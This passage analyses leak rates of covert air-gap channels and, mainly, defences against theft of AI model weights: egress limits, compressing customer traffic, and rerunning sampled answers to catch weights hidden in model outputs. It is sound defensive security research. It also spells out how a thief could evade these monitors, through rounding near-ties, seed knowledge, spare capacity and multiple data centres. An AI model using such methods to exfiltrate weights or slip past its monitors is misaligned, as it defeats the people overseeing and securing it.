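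Such a table is good evidence that these channels threaten keys and passwords, but weak evidence that they threaten people's files, because its example files are small. The image is only about 3 kilobytes, and the document is 5 kilobytes, or two or three pages of plain text. A 3-megabyte photograph would take RAMBO nearly seven hours at its highest speed and almost three days at the speed that works at 7 metres.

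The table overstates how long some secrets take to leak because it uses their nominal sizes. BitWhisper could send the 20 bits that identify a common password in two and a half hours. An attacker can recover the RSA key from half of one prime, about 1,024 bits, which cuts BitWhisper's time from 21 days to just over five.

Guri and his colleagues present BitWhisper as suitable for leaking passwords and other short pieces of sensitive data. Their *BeatCoin* (2018), on stealing the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets, estimates how long various channels would take to leak a 256-bit key but calls BitWhisper a "less relevant alternative" because of its low bit rate. This dismissal seems too quick. BitWhisper needs between 32 hours and 11 days to leak such a key, and the key is worth stealing for as long as the wallet has money in it, which may be years.

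Gligor's method gives a more useful result. His limit for the key-generating site is 8 bits per hour, which is also BitWhisper's top speed. BitWhisper is therefore borderline for that site, dangerous for a wallet, and harmless for a photograph.

Researchers outside the group make the same argument. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) describe a channel that signals by controlling the power state of USB devices, at 0.2 to 1 bit per second. They say such low rates are a reason to focus on short, valuable secrets, such as cryptographic keys, credentials and authentication tokens. At those rates, a 256-bit key takes about 4 to 21 minutes to send.

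### The attacker has to get in first

All of these calculations leave out the hardest part of the attack, which is getting malware onto a computer that has no network connection and then having a receiver close by. BitWhisper needs a second infected computer within 40 centimetres, and SmartAttack needs an infected watch on the wrist of someone who works near the computer. RAMBO needs a radio within 7 metres. In SPECTER's radio version, the antenna touched the USB cable. A critic can reasonably say that an attacker with this much access has easier ways to steal a key, and that neither the channel's rate nor the secret's size limits the danger.

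ESET (2021), a security company, examined all 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All were built for espionage, and all used USB drives to carry data across the gap. About half could only send data out, while the rest could also carry commands in. ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical channels such as heat or radio. It mentions Guri's work, but advises defenders to protect against methods seen in real attacks before worrying about those that haven't been.

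A USB drive that carries out 2 gigabytes once a week averages about 26,000 bits per second, 26 times the highest speed in the RAMBO tests. An attacker who has such a drive gains very little from a radio channel, even for a large file.

The published cases since 2021 fit the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that stole files from a government organisation in the European Union. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Advanced Threat Group GoldenJackal Exploits Air-Gapped Systems*, the group had earlier targeted a South Asian embassy in Belarus, using a tool that moved malicious files by USB drive. Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026) reports that a group backed by North Korea used removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out.

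Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* summarises a case from June 2026, in which an investigation by the security company Sygnia traced Chinese spies in a network without internet access back to 2016. The spies had got in through a chain of internal servers that linked the network to a public website. They used no exotic channel, and no one has reported that they used a drive. Because the network was still connected to its owner's other machines, it had no air gap by the usual definition.

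This evidence is incomplete because security companies find new malware largely through reports that their software sends back, and air-gapped computers don't send any. ESET calls this a significant blind spot and notes that several of the 17 sets ran for years before anyone exposed them. Three of the 17 were known only from leaked documents, so ESET had no samples to examine. *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) mentions an unconfirmed claim from 2013 that malware nicknamed BadBIOS was passing signals between laptops by ultrasound, but ESET knew of no peer-reviewed case of any such attack.

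The lack of cases is still fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare. Malware would need code to signal by heat or radio, and ESET's study would have been a likely place for it to turn up. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence that nobody has done it, because an attacker skilled enough to use one of these channels would probably also be among the hardest to catch.

### Getting data out after one success

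The researchers accept that the attacker has to get in first. In slides for a security conference, Guri (2018) gives the example of a USB drive that somebody left in the car park of a US military base in the Middle East. The drive carried a worm called Agent.BTZ, which reached classified networks and took the Pentagon nearly a year to remove. Since attackers can infect such networks, Guri assumes that they have already done so and asks how they would get data out. *Talking to the Airgap* lists tampered hardware and compromised suppliers as other ways in.

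Agent.BTZ is a poor example here, because people who plug in stray drives may carry data out the same way. The argument is much stronger for a compromised supplier. If an attacker hides malware in a computer before delivery, the malware gets through the air gap once, without a drive. The keys it is meant to steal don't exist until the owner starts using the computer, so the attacker needs a way to get them out later. Choi and colleagues point out that full control of the computer does not provide one. If the owner lets no portable devices in or out, a slow physical channel may be the only way left.

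For a computer with no network connection, the rate matters again, and so does the time a receiver spends in range. The slower channels can leak more than their rates suggest, because their receivers are often nearby for ordinary reasons. Someone who wears an infected watch while working at a computer for eight hours could carry away 144,000 bits at 5 bits per second. A visitor who brings a hidden radio within 3 metres for one minute gets 60,000 bits at RAMBO's highest speed. Two desktop computers may stand side by side for years. If they are idle for ten hours a night, BitWhisper could pass 80 bits each night and a 256-bit key in four nights. All three channels could leak a key in these conditions, although their rates differ by a factor of up to 450,000.

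People are also more likely to notice some channels than others. SPECTER can set off notifications on the computer, make a phone's charging indicator go on and off, or interrupt a mouse. Choi and colleagues accept that the attacker has to wait until the computer is unattended if people would notice these effects. A channel usable only for an hour at night can still leak several keys.

### Two sites with the same computer

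These attacks depend on so many conditions that a defender can often stop an attack completely by removing just one. The Orange Book's designers mostly had to slow channels down, since the programs had to share a machine. An owner of air-gapped computers can keep them more than 40 centimetres from any others, which was too far for the heat to be detected in the BitWhisper tests. Removing the loudspeakers stops the ultrasound. In the RAMBO tests, a copper enclosure blocked the radio signal, although Guri considers enclosures too costly for wide use. Monitoring memory for suspicious activity is less attractive, because he found that it produced many false alarms.

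Which of these measures is worth the money depends on the site. Suppose an air-gapped computer holds a signing key and a large archive of documents, and staff move files to and from it on USB drives every day. The drives can carry out the key and the archive equally well, so blocking heat or radio would hardly reduce the risk. The owner should follow ESET's advice and deal with the drives.

The second organisation allows no portable devices near the computer, but it can't be sure that its supplier is honest. Its archive is fairly safe, because leaking a single gigabyte at 1,000 bits per second would take about three months of continuous transmission with a receiver within 3 metres. Its key isn't safe, because every channel in the table could leak it within two days. The organisation therefore has good reason to pay for the copper, or to move the key into separate hardware that signs documents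 without giving the key to the computer.

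## Model weights behind a limit on outgoing data

That organisation's archive was fairly safe because of its size, and the weights of a leading AI model are much larger. One terabyte would take about 2,500 years to leak even at 100 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" bandwidth.

Gligor's rule for keys, which divides the size of the secret by its useful life, allows a high leak rate for a secret as large as a model's weights. If a one-terabyte model would be useful to a thief for a year, its owner can prevent the thief from getting all of it within that year by keeping the leak below about 250,000 bits per second. Gligor's limit for 64-bit keys was 0.002 bits per second, about a hundred million times lower.

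With so much room, the owner can cap everything that leaves over the network, permitted or not, without having to hunt for covert channels one by one. This is called egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in.

An AI company sells its model's answers, which leave by the same route that stolen weights would. The company can't set the limit below its customers' traffic without turning some of them away. So how well the limit protects the weights depends on how large the weights are compared with a day's answers.

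### From security levels to egress limits

In 2024, the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which sorts defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers they can stop. SL1 stops only amateurs. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, SL3 is meant to stop more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and SL5 is for an organisation that is a priority target of a state's hackers. The RAND report also distinguishes 38 ways of attacking weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company that one of the report's co-authors runs.

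Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed upload limits in the same year. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post that accompanies Rinberg and colleagues' paper, Greenblatt also observed that text is easier to compress than weights. A company could therefore compress its answers, send them over a narrower connection and expand them on the other side.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's systems. Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the controls experimental, whereas many of the company's other new measures followed established practice. To set up the controls, the company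 had to find out how data flowed out of its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and saw the limits as a step in that direction.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic no longer called the controls preliminary and listed them first among ten notable measures. It claimed only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the next report, notes that egress limits are again among the ten measures. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which. None of these descriptions gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

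Anthropic designed these defences mainly against criminals, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover states that use new kinds of attack, and the August commentary reports Anthropic's view that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers. The company's 2026 scaling policy nevertheless includes SL4, RAND's second-highest security level, in its recommendations to the industry, according to another commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that companies could adopt.

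RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are too small for their size to protect them. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and warns that they can leak through "low-bandwidth channels", such as conversations or a screen that somebody can see. An egress limit measured in gigabytes cannot protect these secrets, and it cannot protect keys either. One terabyte a day is about 93 million bits per second, so a 256-bit key, even one that unlocks a stolen encrypted copy of the weights, gets out in about three microseconds.

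### How much there is to steal, and how much goes out

The companion post assumes that a leading model takes up about one terabyte, which is probably too low. A commenter cites Elon Musk's statements that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 will have 6 trillion. At 4 or 8 bits per parameter, the earlier models would take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes and Grok-5 would take up 3 to 6. Anthropic's "multi-terabyte" figure fits this range.

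The post estimates that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in November 2025. The post assumes that each token takes 2 bytes and that half the tokens are output, and it guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter.

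The post miscalculates the size of 1 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each as 500 gigabytes. The correct size is 2 terabytes, which makes the final figure 4 terabytes a day. But half is probably too high a share for output, as the post acknowledges. The reader suggests 10%, which lowers the estimate to 0.8 terabytes a day. The table adds two estimates based on the reader's figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Text sent out per day |
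|---|---|
| OpenRouter × 4, as the post gives it | 1 TB |
| The same, with the multiplication corrected | 4 TB |
| The same, with output at 10% of tokens | 0.8 TB |
| OpenAI's service for developers, October 2025, without ChatGPT | 1.7 TB |
| Google, July 2025 | 7 TB |

The last two rows are also based on the assumption that 10% of tokens are output, and nobody outside these companies knows the true share. The reader settled on 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights, and the same range for the text one data centre sends out each day. The post's author largely agreed.

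### Why the limit buys about a day

If the weights and the daily traffic are both one terabyte, and the company sets the limit at normal traffic, then

time to steal the weights = size of the weights ÷ daily limit = 1 day.

With the reader's ranges, the answer could be anything from 2.4 hours to 10 days.

One day is the worst case because the thief has to use the entire connection, leaving none for customers. Another reader asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The author agreed that someone probably would, and said the estimate is easy to scale. A thief who takes over 10% of the traffic needs ten days.

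The same reader raised the more serious problem that a real limit needs spare capacity for busy periods, which a thief can use without displacing any customers. If normal traffic is 1 terabyte a day and the limit is 1.2 terabytes, the thief can quietly take 0.2 terabytes a day and have the whole model in five days. If the limit is 2 terabytes a day, the quiet theft takes one day, and a thief willing to cause an outage can use the full limit and finish in 12 hours.

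The author replied that the buffer probably wouldn't change the order of magnitude, and suggested a limit that allows short bursts but caps the total over a longer period, such as a day. This helps when afternoons are busy and nights are quiet, because the cap only has to cover the total traffic of the busiest day, rather than a full day at the rate of the busiest minute. It doesn't help when traffic varies from day to day, such as when a new model comes out and usage surges.

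### Compressing the customers' text

Compressing the answers slows a thief only if the company also lowers the limit on outgoing data, which compression lets it do without turning customers away.

Rinberg and colleagues' lossless method uses a language model to predict each token from the ones before it. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes up about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with a 90% probability needs about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10, compared with about 17 for an uncompressed token. The receiver runs the same model outside the protected area, makes the same predictions, and reconstructs the text exactly. This model can be a small public one that isn't worth stealing.

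An ordinary open model compressed text from a large collection of real chatbot conversations to 18% of its original size. The researchers then trained adapters, small add-ons that specialise a model, for ten topics. The right adapter reduced the text to 9% of its original size. A program that chose the adapter from the customer's question alone reached 10%, although it picked the right topic only 55% of the time. Even the wrong adapters averaged 13%, because all the adapters were trained on the same kind of conversation.

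A company can reduce its outgoing data further if it doesn't have to deliver the exact words. Rinberg and colleagues asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible while keeping enough to infer the correct result. The rewritten answers were about a quarter as long, but their compressed size fell only by about half, because removing stock phrases such as "Step 1" made the text harder to predict.

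The table compares the post's estimates with the model's size divided by the compressed traffic. Both assume one terabyte of weights, one terabyte of text a day before compression, and no spare capacity.

| Method | Compressed size | Traffic per day | Post's estimate | Size ÷ traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 TB | 1 day | 1 day |
| Language model | 18% | 180 GB | 5 days | 5.6 days |
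| Language model with adapters | 9–10% | 90–100 GB | 10 days | 10–11 days |
| Shortened answers | about 3% | 30 GB | 20 days | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 0.6–4 GB | 250 days, if it worked | 250–1,700 days |

The post's figure of 20 days is cautious, since it simply doubles the previous estimate. But the researchers measured the 3% on competition mathematics and short programming tasks, where a brief answer is often enough. They didn't test whether shortened explanations were still clear or useful for teaching, and a summary wouldn't satisfy a customer who wants a 2,000-word essay.

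The lossless estimates are more reliable because they come from real conversations and customers still get the text unchanged. In practice, though, both sides have to calculate exactly the same probabilities, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. Images and video also don't compress like chatbot text, so a company that sends them out has to set a limit high enough to allow for them.

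### Ten yes-or-no answers

The estimate of 250 days depends on a method adapted from the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the protected area tries to solve the customer's problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The large model answers them, and the small one revises its work. The large model's side can run an identical copy of the small model to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to cross the boundary, at one bit each.

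Rinberg and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. They counted the problems that Haiku got wrong and Opus got right, and measured how many Haiku could solve after ten questions. The result was 23% to 72% on easier sets of problems and 7% to 38% on harder ones. (The 72% comes from a set with only 12 such problems.)

Much of this improvement did not depend on Opus. Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and it did better on competition mathematics.

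| Problems | Number | Solved when Haiku answers | Solved when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Opus also had the correct solution for reference when it answered, which it wouldn't have for a customer's question. Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought only small, inconsistent gains. The post says the method is not ready for use.

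When the questions fail, the company can send the full answer compressed, but those answers then make up most of the traffic. If the questions handled 30% of the text and adapted models compressed the rest, the limit would delay theft of the weights by about 16 days. If the questions handled 90%, the delay would be about 79 days. The questions would have to work almost every time for the delay to get near 250 days.

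At this scale, small overheads matter too. An internet message normally carries at least 320 bits of addressing and other control data. A typical answer to one of the programming tasks is about 2,700 bits long before compression, so sending each ten-bit reply in its own message would only reduce the data sent to about 12% of that. The company would have to bundle many replies into each message.

A cap on bytes also doesn't count information carried by the timing of messages. If a company sends a billion answers a day and a thief could convey 10 extra bits through the timing of each, that would add 1.25 gigabytes a day. Covert channels like this matter more when the limit is tight, since the extra data would be negligible next to a limit of 1 terabyte but would add nearly a third to a limit of 4 gigabytes.

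### Many data centres and growing traffic

A large AI company runs its models in many data centres. If each one holds a full copy of the weights, a thief with access to several can take a different part from each, as with the ten servers that shared a private key. Dividing the reader's figures for Google among ten data centres gives 700 gigabytes a day at each. At that rate, a thief with access to one data centre would need about a day and a half to take a one-terabyte model. Access to all ten would cut that to less than three and a half hours.

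The post describes an even faster case, in which an attacker breaks into 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A company therefore has to calculate its limit for all the copies together.

The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights, because a thief will look for an unprotected one. Anthropic's February report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. In 2025, the company required partners that run its models to have equivalent security controls, but it did not include egress limits in its examples. According to the August commentary, Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, partly because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies.

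Growing traffic weakens the limit even if nobody makes a mistake. Google's monthly total of tokens doubled between May and July 2025, from about 500 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At that pace, traffic growth would cancel out a fivefold gain from compression in less than five months, and a tenfold gain in less than seven. Two months is too short a period to extrapolate from confidently, and the weights are growing too. But the protection stays the same only if the weights grow as fast as the compressed traffic, and a doubling from Grok-4 to Grok-5 wouldn't be enough at anything close to Google's pace.

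The position also differs from model to model. A cheap, popular model may have small weights and a great deal of traffic, which is the worst combination. If it takes up 100 gigabytes and sends out 1 terabyte a day, the limit buys 2.4 hours. (A thief may also be able to compress the weights, which would shorten all of these times.)

A model that the company keeps to itself is much easier to protect. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best released one. Such a model still has to send answers to the company's staff, but not to customers, so the limit on its outgoing data could be far lower. This is fortunate because an unreleased model may well be the one a thief wants most.

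### People who carry out disks

An egress limit applies only to the network. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, so an insider who can copy the weights onto one can walk out with the whole model, however low the limit is.

Anthropic has other measures against taking the weights out on a disk. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also restricts where staff can store weights, monitors its offices and destroys old storage media securely. These measures are meant to stop ordinary employees and outsiders who have stolen one employee's account. Anthropic explicitly excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, and they are the people best placed to use a disk.

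The limit is still useful against insiders because somebody who could have sent the weights from home now has to enter a data centre, handle the equipment and leave with it, which is riskier and leaves more evidence. The limit also stops a remote attacker who has no accomplice on site.

The post goes further and considers a state seizing an entire data centre. If opening the equipment destroyed the processors, the limit might delay the theft long enough for the owner to recover them. The author concedes that this is "probably wrong in some way", since a state might get past the enclosures. The limit seems unlikely to matter much in that case, because whoever holds the building can also replace the cable.

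### Time to notice

A limit on outgoing data doesn't have to stop the theft alone, but it is meant to keep a thief from taking the whole model in one quick operation. Detection is useless against a theft that fast because the weights are gone before anyone can respond.

The post distinguishes thefts that finish before people can intervene, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that newer models have overtaken the stolen one by the end, perhaps after two years. Limits on outgoing data turn a fast theft into one that takes days or weeks, and monitoring must then detect it before it finishes.

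A limit on outgoing data is more practical if it only has to delay a theft until the company can stop it. To make the theft of one terabyte take two years, a company would have to limit outgoing data to about 1.4 gigabytes a day. That is around 0.14% of the traffic in the example, and no reliable method compresses text that far. But if the company is confident that it can detect and stop a theft within three days, the limit can be 333 gigabytes a day. The basic language-model method reduces the traffic to 180 gigabytes a day, which leaves plenty of room for busy periods. A thief who used only the spare capacity would need six and a half days.

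The limit also makes monitoring easier, because a thief has to choose between speed and stealth. Using a large share of the connection causes unusual traffic or failed requests. A thief who uses less has to stay hidden for much longer, perhaps by concealing pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, which a company can try to detect by checking those answers.

The limit's simplicity is another advantage. The author estimates that it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable of limited capacity, so an engineer can check that it works. Monitoring is much harder to check because a company can't be sure it would notice a new kind of attack. The limit holds against any attack that uses the network, as long as the attacker can't change the limit. Exceptions are the main danger, since every permitted transfer outside the limit is a possible route for the weights. In 2025, Anthropic said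 it was still reducing the exceptions to its security controls in general.

The least certain part of the argument is how long detection takes. The August commentary describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including one it had not generally released. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then the model had been reachable for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, a limit that made the transfer take ten days would be too loose, while one that made it take 20 days would leave the company several days to respond. A theft of weights should be easier to notice than misuse of a key because it involves a terabyte of extra data, but only if the company monitors every connection the data could leave through.

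## Checking model responses for hidden weights

A company can watch or close most of the connections out of its data centre, but not the one that carries its customers' answers. A thief who controls the server running the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, and an accomplice with an ordinary account could collect them, while the total amount of outgoing data would look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that reduces the share of this traffic that can carry hidden data, without changing the amount of traffic.

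### Rerunning a sample of the answers

A language model uses a random number to pick each token, with more likely tokens picked more often. A program generates the whole sequence of random numbers from a starting value called a seed. In principle, the same model with the same prompt and seed will always write the same answer, so a different answer points to a fault or tampering.

The defender therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and uses a trusted copy of the model to work out which token the model should have picked at each position, given the logged text up to that point. It uses the logged text rather than writing a new answer, because one different word would change everything after it. The server can check every position in a single pass, which makes checking an answer roughly three to five times more efficient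 than writing it. The checks also reveal ordinary bugs, which gives a company another reason to run them.

### The freedom that rounding leaves

If honest servers always matched the verifier exactly, a thief couldn't change a single token in a checked answer without getting caught. They don't always match, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server groups its calculations differently from a quiet one. These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

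Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and drew the answers as a branching tree. At about 5% of the points in the tree, the model continued in two different ways. On their own server, where they controlled the workload, a small Llama model branched at only 0.2% of points. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) compared honest answers from four open models with a rerun and found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens. Between 41% and 87% of the answers had at least one mismatch, so a defender who treated every mismatch as theft would flag a large share of honest answers.

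Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely rounding alone is to make an honest server pick the token in the log, and they flag the token if that likelihood is below a threshold. This test accepts the runner-up in a near-tie but flags an unrelated word. Ignoring a few mismatches per answer would be too lenient, because a token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary can carry about 16 bits.

The tokens that pass are the thief's remaining capacity. If only one token would pass at some position, the thief can't send anything there. If two would pass, the choice between them is worth at most one bit. In general,

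capacity of an answer = sum over its positions of log₂(number of tokens that would pass).

If one position in 20 had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, the capacity would be 0.05 bits per token, about 0.3% of the original 16 bits per token. This is a worst case in which the thief exploits every near-tie perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller.

### A game between a thief and a warden

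A game defines what "secure" means here. The thief has a program inside the server and a partner outside. The program knows a random secret of n bits, and the partner can send prompts and read the answers. The two can agree on a strategy before the game starts, but after that they can communicate only through prompts and answers. A warden watches M answers, with one limit on how many to inspect and another on how many alarms to raise.

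The warden wins if it raises an alarm on a dishonest answer within those limits, or if the partner can't state the whole secret at the end. The thief wins if the partner gets the secret or the warden exceeds either limit, so the warden can't win by accusing everybody. A warden is "exfiltration secure" for a chosen probability P if every thief with realistic computing power has less than probability P of winning.

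This definition is better than a limit in bits per second because it includes the size of the secret, and a warden that is secure for a terabyte of data can still be insecure for something as small as a key.

It also exposes a weakness that no warden can remove. A thief can put the whole secret in one answer and hope the warden doesn't inspect it. If the warden inspects 1% of answers, this works 99% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues say this isn't feasible in practice. That is true for weights, because no answer is a terabyte long, but a 256-bit key needs only 16 tokens at 16 bits each, about the length of a short sentence.

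### Size and capacity in one formula

Their most general theorem covers a thief who knows the seed. If an answer has L tokens and the threshold allows r bits per token, every answer that passes has a probability of at least 1 in 2^(L × r). Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(L × r) different answers can pass, and the thief's choice among them can convey at most L × r bits.

For a secret of n bits, this limits the partner's chance of naming it to 2^(L × r) ÷ 2ⁿ. A blind guess would succeed one time in 2ⁿ anyway. Subtracting that gives the thief's advantage:

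advantage ≤ (2^(L × r) − 1) ÷ 2ⁿ.

Like the earlier bound on g-leakage, this one comes from counting the possible outputs. The table assumes answers of 100 tokens and a threshold of 0.1 bits per token, so each answer can carry 10 bits.

| Secret | Bits (n) | Greatest advantage from one answer | Answers needed for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 16 sites | 4 | No useful limit | 1 |
| Common password | 20 | 0.1% | 2 |
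| DES key | 56 | 1 in 70 trillion | 6 |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 1 in 10⁷⁴ | 26 |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | Practically zero | 800 billion |

The keys look very safe in the third column only because it covers a single answer. Capacities add up across answers, and 26 answers are not many.

The thief's chance of winning the whole game is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the share of answers that the warden doesn't inspect. The second is 2^(C − n), where C is the total capacity of all the answers, and the third is the chance that false alarms use up the warden's limit first. If the warden inspects 1% of answers, the first term alone is 99%, so this guarantee is almost worthless unless the warden inspects nearly everything. The practical argument for sampling is instead that a thief who wants a terabyte has to tamper with a very large number of answers.

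The total C also includes log₂ M bits for the thief's choice of which answers to tamper with. Rinberg and colleagues aren't sure that anyone could exploit this. For a million answers it comes to about 20 bits, which is negligible compared with a model's weights but enough to identify a common password.

### Half a per cent of the traffic

The experiments tested the method on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. For each model, they varied the threshold and compared the share of honest tokens the method flagged by mistake with the amount of information a thief could still send.

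The score gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of honest tokens on the largest model, Qwen3-30B, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second check. It tests whether the token was among the model's most probable choices before the random number was applied. They classify a token as dangerous if it fails both checks and as suspicious if it fails only the first.

With both checks, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic from Qwen3-30B for hidden data. If a company sends out 1 terabyte a day, that is at most 5 gigabytes, so stealing a one-terabyte model takes at least 200 days instead of one. The checks were slightly less effective with long prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens. They could also be less effective with some forms of speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its answers, because more tokens then count as legitimate.

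The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻² per cent (0.01%) in the introduction. The lower figure is almost certainly right. The charts measure false positives in per cent, so somebody could easily have read 10⁻² off the axis and left out the percent sign in the abstract. A summary of the paper by MATS, the research programme in which several of its authors took part, also gives 0.01%.

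About 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false positive if the false-positive rate were 0.01% per token, compared with more than 99% if the rate were 1%.

### From flagged tokens to an alarm

One terabyte a day is about 500 billion tokens at 2 bytes each. Even at the lower rate, checking them all would wrongly flag 50 million. A company needs a rule for when to act on these flags, and Rinberg and colleagues left that rule for the company to choose.

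Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper, tried the simplest rule, which raises the alarm at the first dangerous token. It gave a false alarm in 98% to 100% of sequences of 250 honest answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seeds, because the tokens that thief used were common enough to count only as suspicious rather than dangerous.

On Qwen3-30B, the missed attack ran at an estimated 0.12 bits per token, which is about 0.75% of 16 bits and somewhat more than the published 0.5%. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the settings may differ and a company could also choose to act on suspicious tokens. But the difference suggests that the 0.5% figure depends on what the company does with those tokens.

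(The false alarms are also further evidence for the 0.01%. In one set of tests on a Llama model, 98.4% of the honest sequences set off the alarm. Since the researchers drew these sequences at random from a pool of 250 answers, this implies that only about four answers in the pool contained a dangerous token. The pool had some 52,000 tokens, so the rate was around 0.01%. At 1%, there would have been about 500 dangerous tokens.)

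Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers into a running score that starts at 1. The score rises after an answer with the kind of mismatch that is rare in honest traffic, and otherwise falls or stays level. The steps are chosen so that honest traffic can't raise the score on average. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever triggering it, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning £1 into £200. Allowing for errors in setting up the monitor, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the hardware stay as they were during a trusted trial period.

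The new monitor caught the thief without the seeds in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. That is an excellent result for weights but a less good one for keys. Multiplying the median number of answers by their average length and the estimated leak rate gives about 130 bits leaked before the alarm on the smaller Llama model. On the other three models it gives 470 to 740 bits, so a 256-bit key would have leaked before the alarm.

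A thief who knows the seeds can make tampering look more like rounding. On Qwen3-30B, the monitor never caught such a thief at 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate tested on that model. Over 250 answers, that is about 2,100 bits, enough for eight keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that rates this low could slow bulk theft enough but wouldn't stop the theft of small secrets. Their tests assume that the accomplice receives the model's token probabilities with each answer. Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these, so a thief there might have to use a lower rate.

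### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

Rinberg and colleagues use the same three regimes as the post in the previous section: fast (over before anybody can react), intermediate (days or weeks) and slow (months or years). Their example of a slow leak is 1% of the weights per month. At that rate, stealing all the weights would take more than eight years.

As with a limit on outgoing data, the thief has to choose between speed and stealth. The defender tries to make the thief send hidden data so slowly that the theft isn't worth finishing. The table compares the rates from both papers, assuming that a company sends out 500 billion tokens a day and a thief can tamper with all of them. The last column uses answers of 280 tokens, the average for Qwen3-30B in the later tests.

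| Case | Hidden bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time for 1 terabyte | Answers for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 16 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1 |
| Thief without seeds, missed by the simple alarm | 0.12 | 7.5 GB | 133 days | 8 |
| Published limit of 0.5% | 0.08 | 5 GB | 200 days | 12 |
| Thief with seeds, missed by the new monitor | 0.03 | 1.9 GB | 530 days | about 30 |

A thief who controls only a tenth of the traffic would need about five and a half years at the published limit.

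A slow theft may be worthless because the stolen model is out of date by the time it is complete. Replacing the model early also limits theft, much like rotating a key. If the company removes the old weights from its servers after 100 days, a thief who needed 200 days has only half the model and can't get the rest from those servers.

This argument is convincing if the thief is a competitor who wants to sell access to a leading model. It is weaker if the model is dangerous in itself. A model that can help someone break into computers doesn't lose that ability when a better one comes out, and a buyer with nothing comparable might settle for one that is 18 months old. So whether 200 days is long enough depends on what the thief wants the weights for.

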